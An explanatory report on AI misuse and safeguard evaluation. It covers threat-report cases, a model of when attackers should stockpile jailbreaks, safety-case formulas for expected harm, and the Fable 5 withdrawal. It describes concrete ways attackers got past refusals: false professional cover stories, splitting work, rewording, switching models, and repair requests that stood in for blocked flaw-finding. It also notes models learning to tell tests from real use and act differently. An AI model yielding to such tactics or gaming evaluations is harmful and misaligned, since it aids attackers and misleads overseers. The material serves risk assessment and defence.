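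Later evidence makes the general account more believable. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that criminals, activists and other states' spies had adopted similar methods. This time Anthropic published indicators for many of the cases, and Microsoft had separately described the methods used in one of them. None of this confirms the 80 to 90% figure for the 2025 campaign.

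### Whether a test would have predicted it

Testing Claude with direct requests would probably have given reassuring results, because Anthropic had trained it extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. A case from the 2026 report gives a rough idea of how such a test might have gone. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who wanted help with malware and phishing pages. The safeguards were less effective once the user split the work into smaller pieces.

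A standard jailbreak test that included false professional identities would have predicted part of the campaign, since a high success rate would have warned Anthropic that Claude believed such stories too readily. But tests like the MLCommons benchmark send one harmful request in one message and grade one answer. In the espionage campaign, most of the harm came from combining steps that looked harmless. A grader who saw only the results of a network scan would have had little reason to call them unsafe.

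A more realistic test would give an agent a simulated company network, a cover story and a series of small jobs, with the developer's monitoring switched on. The testers would record how far the agent got before it was detected. CAISI's exploit-development tasks for GLM-5.2 covered part of this, but they ran without a developer's monitoring, so they could not show how long an attacker could operate before the monitoring caught it.

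### How attackers got help in 2026

Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes how several attackers dealt with refusals. Because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, the report cannot be used to determine what share of attackers needed a jailbreak.

| Users | What the safeguards did | How the users got help |
|---|---|---|
| People linked to Chinese local security agencies | Refused to write a report on suppressing unrest | Asked again in a different way, and got guidance naming ten citizens to target |
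| A company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Refused some requests | Used milder wording |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Blocked many requests, but not all | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions |
| Iranian surveillance units | Refused open requests for profiling and propaganda | Asked for surveillance software, which Claude often helped to build |
| Operators of deceptive dating apps | Almost never intervened | Gave instructions that looked like ordinary role-play |
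| A platform serving virologists | Blocked dangerous biology requests | Sent them to a competitor's more permissive model |
| A bird flu researcher | Blocked high-risk work on the stronger models | Used Anthropic's weakest models |

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in the last two rows meant harm. The bird flu case is the best evidence in the table that safeguards can help even when a user keeps trying. Anthropic estimates that the weak models gave the researcher mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have given.

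The jailbreaks in the table are simple, and Google described an equally simple one in late 2025. An attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got useful help, and reused the story for several weeks. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who told the model to act as a security expert. It also found that attackers in early 2026 had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" for bypassing the core security of leading models.

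Many users didn't need a jailbreak because they asked for ordinary work. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), accounts running a covert influence campaign asked ChatGPT to write posts, tidy spreadsheets and produce code for managing social media logins. A refusal may stop only one part of an operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations.

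Others used a second model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese defence researcher who ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic could not switch it off by banning the consultant.

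Bans are also less effective when accounts are easy to replace. One fake-news producer in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The virology platform was back within days of its ban. Stolen keys also make misuse look like a legitimate customer's activity, so it is harder for the developer to trace to an attacker.

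Safeguards that refuse too readily can help attackers hide malware. According to CTech, a criminal group pasted biological and nuclear weapon schematics into the comments of its code so that AI security scanners would decline to inspect it.

### Why recorded misuse is a poor estimate of risk

Threat reports include only attackers who were caught, so these cases don't show that attackers in general use crude jailbreaks or that developers can ignore sophisticated ones.

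Suppose 100 attackers use a crude cover story and another 100 use a well-hidden jailbreak. If a company catches 60 of the first group and five of the second, 92% of the attackers in its records will have used the crude method, even though only 50% of all attackers did.

Google saw no breakthroughs by real attackers in early 2026, even though UK AISI had found a strong jailbreak for every system it tested. Attackers may have lacked the skill to find one, found that simple methods were enough, or avoided detection.

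Companies also choose which detected cases to study. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic researchers analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They say better detection may explain part of this increase.

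The 2025 espionage group received the highest possible risk score, although it used only 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue and several low-risk users used more. The group stood out because its software linked the techniques together with little human help. A company that only counted techniques would have missed this.

Each company also sees only part of an attacker's work. Google found a criminal group with a program for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes an AI model helped create the program, but doesn't think the model was Gemini. Another company might have a record of the group's requests to the model, but if the group ran the model on its own computers, there may be no record.

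Past misuse is even weaker evidence about newer models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, in the cases it investigated up to August 2026. Their stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers. Attackers also had little time to try these models. In June, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before making it widely available.

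### When an attacker should save a jailbreak

Attackers might also hold back a good jailbreak until they can use it on a more capable model. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* compares this to governments and criminals stockpiling software exploits. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to find and fix, so an attacker who expects much stronger models soon may prefer to keep it secret.

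The essay describes the choice with a simple model. The chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, and the value of a working jailbreak grows by one unit every *t* months, starting from one unit today. An attacker who waits *d* months can expect

expected value = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is its value if it does. Each month of waiting reduces the chance by the same proportion, at a rate of ln 2/*h*. The value grows by the same amount each month, so its proportional growth, 1/(*t* + *d*), gets smaller. The attacker should wait until the two rates are equal:

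best delay = h/ln 2 − t

If the answer is negative, the attacker should strike immediately. For *t*, the essay uses 4.3 months, METR's estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. The results depend heavily on how long the jailbreak is likely to last.

| Half-life of the jailbreak (h) | Best delay | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
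| 2 months | None | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 8.1 | 3.4 |

If the jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, an attacker who waits 13 months has a slightly worse than even chance that it will still work. The attacker accepts those odds because a success would be worth four times as much. During the wait, the jailbreak would not appear in any threat report, and the developer's safeguards would look stronger than they were.

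The exact delay matters less than it seems, because waiting only six months in this case gives an expected value of 1.7, most of the possible gain. The model also leaves out reasons to hurry, since attackers may need money now, lose interest or get arrested. If the chance that an attacker can still carry out the plan also halves every 12 months, the combined half-life is six months and the best delay falls from 13 months to 4.4.

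The assumption about value has a larger effect. The essay assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value, but acknowledges that growth could be slower or faster. If value doubled every 4.3 months, an attacker whose jailbreak had a 12-month half-life would always gain by waiting longer. If value stopped growing at three units, the attacker would wait only 8.6 months. For example, a thief who wants one company's customer records may gain little from a model that could break into a hundred companies.

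A jailbreak's half-life is also unlikely to be constant. A jailbreak may be most likely to fail when a developer releases a new model with new safeguards, and that new model is what the attacker is waiting for. The evidence on whether jailbreaks carry over to new models is mixed. A jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but UK AISI had to invent a new attack for the later of the two models it compared.

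In the model, an attacker also uses a jailbreak only once. In practice, an attacker could use it quietly on a few valuable targets and still have a good chance of using it later. Attackers also have no reason to save a jailbreak that is easy to replace, such as the cover story in the espionage campaign. The argument applies best to a private jailbreak that took skilled people a long time to find. It does not apply to a copy of an open-weight model, because a jailbreak for that copy never stops working and the copy never becomes more capable.

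According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, though it includes no confirmed case. Successful stockpiling would leave few traces, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence either way. Developers can make stockpiling less attractive by fixing weaknesses faster. If *t* is 4.3 months, waiting is no longer worthwhile once a jailbreak's half-life falls below about three months. An attacker then does best to use a new jailbreak immediately, on a weaker model, where the developer has a chance to detect it.

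## How a safety case turns test results into expected harm

Threat reports leave out attackers who avoid detection, and attack success rates don't show how many people want to attack a model or what they could do with its answers. A developer deciding whether to release a model still needs some estimate of the harm that will follow. One way to produce that estimate is to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.

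*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with the harm, so jailbreaks hardly matter. Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards will keep people from misusing it, and jailbreak tests become part of the evidence.

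*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete argument of the second kind. In it, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, which the developer could measure in deaths or financial damage per year.

The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show separately that the assistant adds no comparable risk by helping anyone else. That has become harder to show. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons, so a safety case for such a model would have to cover those attackers too.

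### Measuring effort instead of success

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording, and the developer records how many requests each tester has gotten answered after a given amount of time. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the model would give without safeguards.

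This produces a curve for each tester, which is more informative than a single success rate. Suppose one tester needs three hours of new work for every request, while another spends 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then three minutes on each request. The first tester would finish five requests sooner, in 15 hours rather than just over 30, but would need 300 hours for 100 requests, compared with 35 for the second.

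Enforcing account bans during testing would make it slow and erratic, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The results depend on the red team's effort, because weak safeguards can look strong if the team doesn't try hard to break them. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, know at least as much about the safeguards, and earn bonuses for raising the estimated risk. Testers shouldn't own shares in the developer, since they would profit from a release.

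### From effort to harm

The developer then estimates the risk in a world without the assistant and in a world with the finished product. For each, it calculates

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The difference between the two risks is the expected extra harm, which the developer compares with its threshold.

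The safeguards affect the result only by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice would need 20 days to get all the useful answers from an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards takes another 40. With the safeguards, the novice has the same chance of success after 60 days as they would have had after 20 without them, but many novices will have given up before day 60.

In an invented example, 1,000 novices a year attempt an attack, and 1% of them would succeed without AI. An unguarded model raises the chance to 4% for anyone who works with it for 20 days, which half of them do, so expected successes rise from 10 to 25 a year. Safeguards increase the time needed to 60 days. Only a tenth of the novices work that long, so expected successes fall to 13. The safeguards cut the extra successes from 15 to 3, even though everyone who persists gets past them.

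A universal jailbreak could undo most of this protection. If finding one took two days and it then worked on every request, novices would need 22 days instead of 60, and nearly half of them would probably still succeed.

By this standard, even the best safeguards in UK AISI's 2025 tests look weak. Its experts needed more than seven hours to break the strongest model, which is a long time for a test but adds less than a day to a project that lasts weeks. A novice would probably need much longer, or never succeed. But a developer that cautiously assumes novices are as skilled as its red team cannot count this difference in its safety case. Banning users and fixing jailbreaks quickly may therefore strengthen the case more than making jailbreaks hard to find.

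Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" and accept that some of its assumptions are false. For example, they assume that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, and that novices send the same requests in the same order whether or not the assistant has safeguards. They think a developer can allow for such errors by choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

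### Monitoring and response after release

Far more people can attack a model after its release than before it, and one of them may publish a jailbreak that the red team missed. The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies:

1. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. It keeps testing while the assistant is in use. Testers may search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as attackers would.
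3. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. The risk rose gradually because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. With the chosen settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, which would leave the developer two months to spare.

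That margin exists only for slow attacks. If a few days of help were enough to cause large-scale harm, a month would be far too long to respond, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The developer's month also starts only when it notices the jailbreak, so attackers who keep the jailbreak secret could use up the two spare months first.

The third policy is impossible for open-weight models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Clymer and colleagues limit their case to assistants that a company runs on its own servers.

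### A simpler formula with invented numbers

A shorter formula is easier to calculate by hand:

expected extra harm = number of attackers × chance of getting past the safeguards before giving up or getting banned × uplift in the chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model, that its help raises their chance of success by two percentage points, and that each success causes $10 million of harm. The developer's threshold is $50 million a year. These numbers are invented, but FAR.AI measured the 0.3% and 99.4% in the table for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first with direct requests and the second under its most successful attack.

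| Situation | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Uplift | Expected extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attackers ask directly | 0.3% | 2 points | $0.6 million |
| One in ten uses the jailbreak | 10.2% | 2 points | $20.4 million |
| All attackers use the jailbreak | 99.4% | 2 points | $198.8 million |
| All attackers use the jailbreak, but the answers don't help them | 99.4% | 0 | $0 |

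The harm in the third row is 331 times the harm in the first. This ratio is 99.4 divided by 0.3, so it doesn't depend on the number of attackers. A developer that tested only direct requests would conclude that expected harm was far below the threshold, when it could be about four times the threshold.

In the last row, the model answers nearly everything and adds no harm. This could happen if the answers are wrong, if a search engine provides the same information, or if the attacker's real obstacle is getting materials. But a high attack success rate is harmless only if the uplift is very close to zero. With these numbers, an uplift above about half a percentage point would push the harm over the threshold.

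FAR.AI measured how often requests succeed, but the formula uses the chance that a person succeeds, which can be very different. If each direct request had an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who needed one answer would have about a 26% chance of getting it within 100 requests. Someone who needed 30 different answers would have almost no chance of getting them all that way, but could get most of them with the jailbreak.

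The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by estimating total harm with and without AI and taking the difference. If 1,000 attackers succeed 5% of the time without AI and 7% with it, AI adds 20 successes. If easier attacks also attract 200 more attackers, AI adds 34.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

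A safeguard that is never bypassed in a test may still be bypassed in use. If each independent attempt has a probability p of bypassing it, the chance of at least one bypass in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in 10,000, that chance is about 9.5% over 1,000 attempts and 63% over 10,000. A tester who sends 1,000 requests would therefore see no bypass about nine times out of ten, but a service that receives a million similar requests should expect about 100 bypasses.

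*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from a small test. Even a request that a model almost always refuses may have a one-in-a-million chance of working. The researchers estimate this chance for every request in the test, even if no harmful answer appears, and then track how the highest chance grows as they add requests.

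To extrapolate, the researchers convert each chance p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, such as one request in 100 or one in 1,000. The points tend to fall on a straight line, which the researchers extend to rarer requests.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest chance by the same proportion. Suppose the best of 100 requests works once in a million tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 requests should work about once in 460 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60.

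Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, with generated requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the most successful of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close.

The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Most of the chances were so low that even these errors were small in absolute terms. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it gives a developer false confidence.

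In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, since this takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they counted any answer that contained the key information. In this test, the method correctly predicted, 75% of the time, when the best request would work on more than half of its tries.

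The method assumes that later requests resemble those in the test. It therefore suits cases where many people try similar things, and a developer could use it to find out that a refusal rate will not hold over many more requests. Like the rule of three, it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

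### The number and persistence of attackers

Testers can measure how likely an attacker is to get past the safeguards and, with expensive trials, how much uplift the model provides, but nobody can measure in advance how many people will try to cause a catastrophe.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk that a single person or very small group starts an epidemic. He used six inputs: how many people have a given level of training, how many of them have the skills, how many would fail or get caught, how many would try in a given year, how likely the attack is to spread, and how many people would die. He estimated that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if AI crossed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards.

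The 90% interval around the second figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a roughly 250-fold range that is almost as large as the 331-fold difference between asking Kimi K3.1 Pro directly and jailbreaking it. For the estimate without AI, Righetti attributes most of the uncertainty to how many trained biologists might turn to terrorism and how deadly the worst epidemics would be. He puts the share of people who would try at well under one in a million a year, and there is no past attack of this kind to check it against.

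Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological attacks was too thin to support any numerical threshold. There is more data on cybercrime, but the baseline level of harm is still unclear. They use an estimate of $500 billion in global harm per year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

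Persistence is nearly as hard to estimate. In the earlier example, 10% of novices were willing to spend 60 days. If the true share were 30%, the extra successes would triple from 3 to 9, with no change in the model or its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts for this figure. Threat reports like Anthropic's help little because they cover only selected cases.

Even a well-measured uplift doesn't translate directly into expected harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future laboratory trial found AI made novices five times as successful. Given that result, their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak only doubled. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert thought that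 several new AI capabilities together would raise the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Both estimates are informed guesses, and they concern different events.

Because the formula multiplies its four inputs, their errors multiply too. If each input could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in the worst case, or typically about nine if the errors are independent. The formula is therefore much better for comparing risks than for estimating total risk. A developer can work out that a new classifier halves the risk without knowing how many attackers there are, because that number cancels out. However, the developer has to estimate the number of attackers to claim that the total risk is below a threshold.

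### Whether the model behaves differently in a test

Test results are also misleading if a model treats testers differently from real users. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the second edition of Bengio's report, Fattahi (2026) writes that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim in their safety case that the model behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. They give two main reasons to think that it isn't pretending to be safe. A model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive testing. The second reason was a judgement about the models of early 2025 and is weaker now. The first covers only deliberate deception. A model could also be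 more careful in tests because its training rewarded caution with questions that look like test questions.

A model that identifies a prompt as a likely test can make the estimate of expected harm too low or too high. It may refuse more than usual, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, or do worse on a capability evaluation, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is. It may also help more readily because it treats the request as having no real consequences, which makes the estimate too high. If a model answered 0.3% of harmful requests in tests but 3% in use, the expected harm would be ten times the estimate, other things equal.

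Jailbreak tests are probably less affected than most by models behaving differently when they recognise a test. A tester using an ordinary account, as GAO's investigators did, can send exactly what an attacker would send, which gives the model few clues that it is being tested. A standard list of harmful questions is easier to recognise. Developers could check for a difference in behaviour by comparing how often a model refuses similar requests in tests and in real traffic.

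### Risk reports in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses the same kind of reasoning for known chemical and biological weapons, but mostly in words. A novice would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so Anthropic worries most about publicly known universal jailbreaks that preserve the quality of the model's answers. Its 2025 report on its safeguards had already singled out this kind of jailbreak.

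Anthropic had predicted that such a jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February, it knew of none that had become public since it introduced its stronger classifiers in May 2025. Bounty hunters and outside testers had found some privately, and the company had fixed all but the most recent. Anthropic rated its contribution to catastrophic risk in this category as "very low but not negligible".

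If a jailbreak works one day in ten, a patient attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards could be much higher than 10%. Over three months, the jailbreak would work on about nine days, and the attacker could save up questions for them. The lack of any known public jailbreak is stronger evidence. Anthropic also searches for private ones, but says it can't tell whether it found none because they don't exist or because it couldn't get into the places where people trade them.

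Two details weaken the part of the argument that depends on a quick response. Fixing the private jailbreaks took longer than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic had also planned to spot jailbreaks by analysing conversations after the fact, but it gave this less priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. Finding jailbreaks therefore depends more on the bounty and on searches of the dark web.

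A larger problem emerged in August. Anthropic's second risk report disclosed that the biological classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, says the company had not noticed the gap earlier and now rates this risk higher than before, though still no worse than "low".

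Better jailbreaks would not have revealed the gap, because testers attack the versions of the model on which the classifiers run. The example safety case includes a claim that safeguards will stay in place, but this claim rests mainly on the developer's commitments and the view that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. Anthropic's experience suggests that the claim needs regular checks of every route to the model. The actual harm depends on how many contractors wanted to build a weapon. Probably very few did, but again nobody knows the number.

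Anthropic's August report contains a formal model of expected harm. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the model covers harm from AI systems pursuing their own goals and divides it into eight main pathways. For misuse, the 2026 work that comes closest to a full calculation is the proposal by Anterola and colleagues for common thresholds across all companies.

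Anterola and colleagues also multiply expected harm by a factor for how a developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public API, less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers, and can be more than 1 for open weights because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. If the factors were 0.2 for vetted customers and 3 for open weights, a model that caused $20 million of extra harm through a public API would cause $4 million with vetted customers and $60 million with open weights. They say their values are illustrations, and that developers should use the calculation to inform where they set thresholds, but not to decide whether to release a model.

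Timm and colleagues point out that any such estimate also depends on what the developer assumes about other companies' models, because attackers can switch between them. If a competitor's model already gives the same help for $58, a second model that gives it adds almost no harm. But every company could use that excuse, and the total harm would stay high. Anthropic therefore also assesses the risk there would be if all developers had models and safeguards like its own. The comparison with other models came up again in 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 over a single jailbreak.

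## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over one jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, which anyone could use, had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software and networks. Three days later the US government restricted both models because of a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

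### From release to return

Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI may have come closest. On release day, UK AISI's Xander Davies wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

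On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had a financial reason not to report this.

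A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes, starting at 1 p.m. on 12 June, to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models worldwide that night. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the US government had never before used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in wide public use.

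Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon's report is not public. The fullest account of it comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She says Anthropic is not paying her, according to The Atlantic, as quoted in Willison (2026).

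In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to check the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked it to. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

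A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so the repair shows where the flaw was. A script that tests the repair may have to trigger the flaw, and an attacker could use that script as a starting point. The same output can therefore look like routine maintenance to a programmer and hacking help to a security official.

Fable 5 refused one request and then answered another that revealed much the same information, which makes this a jailbreak, though not necessarily a dangerous one. Moussouris disagrees, arguing that it wasn't a bypass because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

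### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw the letter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

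Officials also objected to Anthropic's response, though the accounts below all come from people with a stake in the dispute. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

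The best argument for the government is that a jailbreak is more dangerous when the model is more capable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert. An official told Axios that other models did not worry the government in the same way because they were less capable than Mythos. If several companies had got past the safeguards within three days, officials could not be sure how far the technique would go. Pausing access was also reversible, unlike letting an exploit reach an attacker.

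In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator thezvi finds this partly convincing. He denies that there was a jailbreak, but thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down and that the government deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. That is a good reason for pausing the model for a few days so experts could test the technique, but a weaker reason for keeping it offline for two and a half weeks.

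The public cannot check whether the government had stronger evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish its order. In S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler gave no findings from the evaluation. Nolan relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the report did not give their reasons. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. Evidence of such use would have justified urgent action far better than Amazon's test alone.

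Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Some critics therefore saw the order as punishment, which Sacks denied. Others blamed Anthropic for advertising how dangerous its model was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

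### Would this standard stop every release?

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It argued that withdrawing models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

Anthropic is right if the standard is that a model must have no known jailbreaks. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the commercial tester 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN also counted 91 that worked on Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout.

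A theoretical result also suggests that no developer could meet this standard. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The proof does not show how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, so it does not excuse weak safeguards.

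However, officials never announced such a standard for all models. They told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. That rule would still affect every leading developer before long as their models improved. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request.

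Many security professionals thought the order would do more harm than the jailbreak. Nearly 150 of them signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared that companies would remove abilities that defenders need, while attackers could turn to foreign models. The letter shows how much these experts value the model, but it is weaker evidence about the jailbreak because most signers had not read Amazon's report.

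### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Fable 5's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than usual is still likely to be blocked. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses this margin to sort jailbreaks by severity. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones get dangerous answers. As a developer widens its safety margin, testers will find more minor jailbreaks, even though the model has become safer.

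Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor. That is hard to reconcile with Davies's statement that UK AISI's jailbreak had extracted "malicious responses". He may have meant that the requests were malicious rather than that the answers were useful, but Anthropic's post does not discuss the difference.

In July, Anthropic published a list of the cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list treats finding flaws as low-risk if other models can find them too, but treats developing exploits as high-risk whether or not other models can do it. Amazon's result doesn't fit neatly into either group, because Fable 5 found flaws and also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them.

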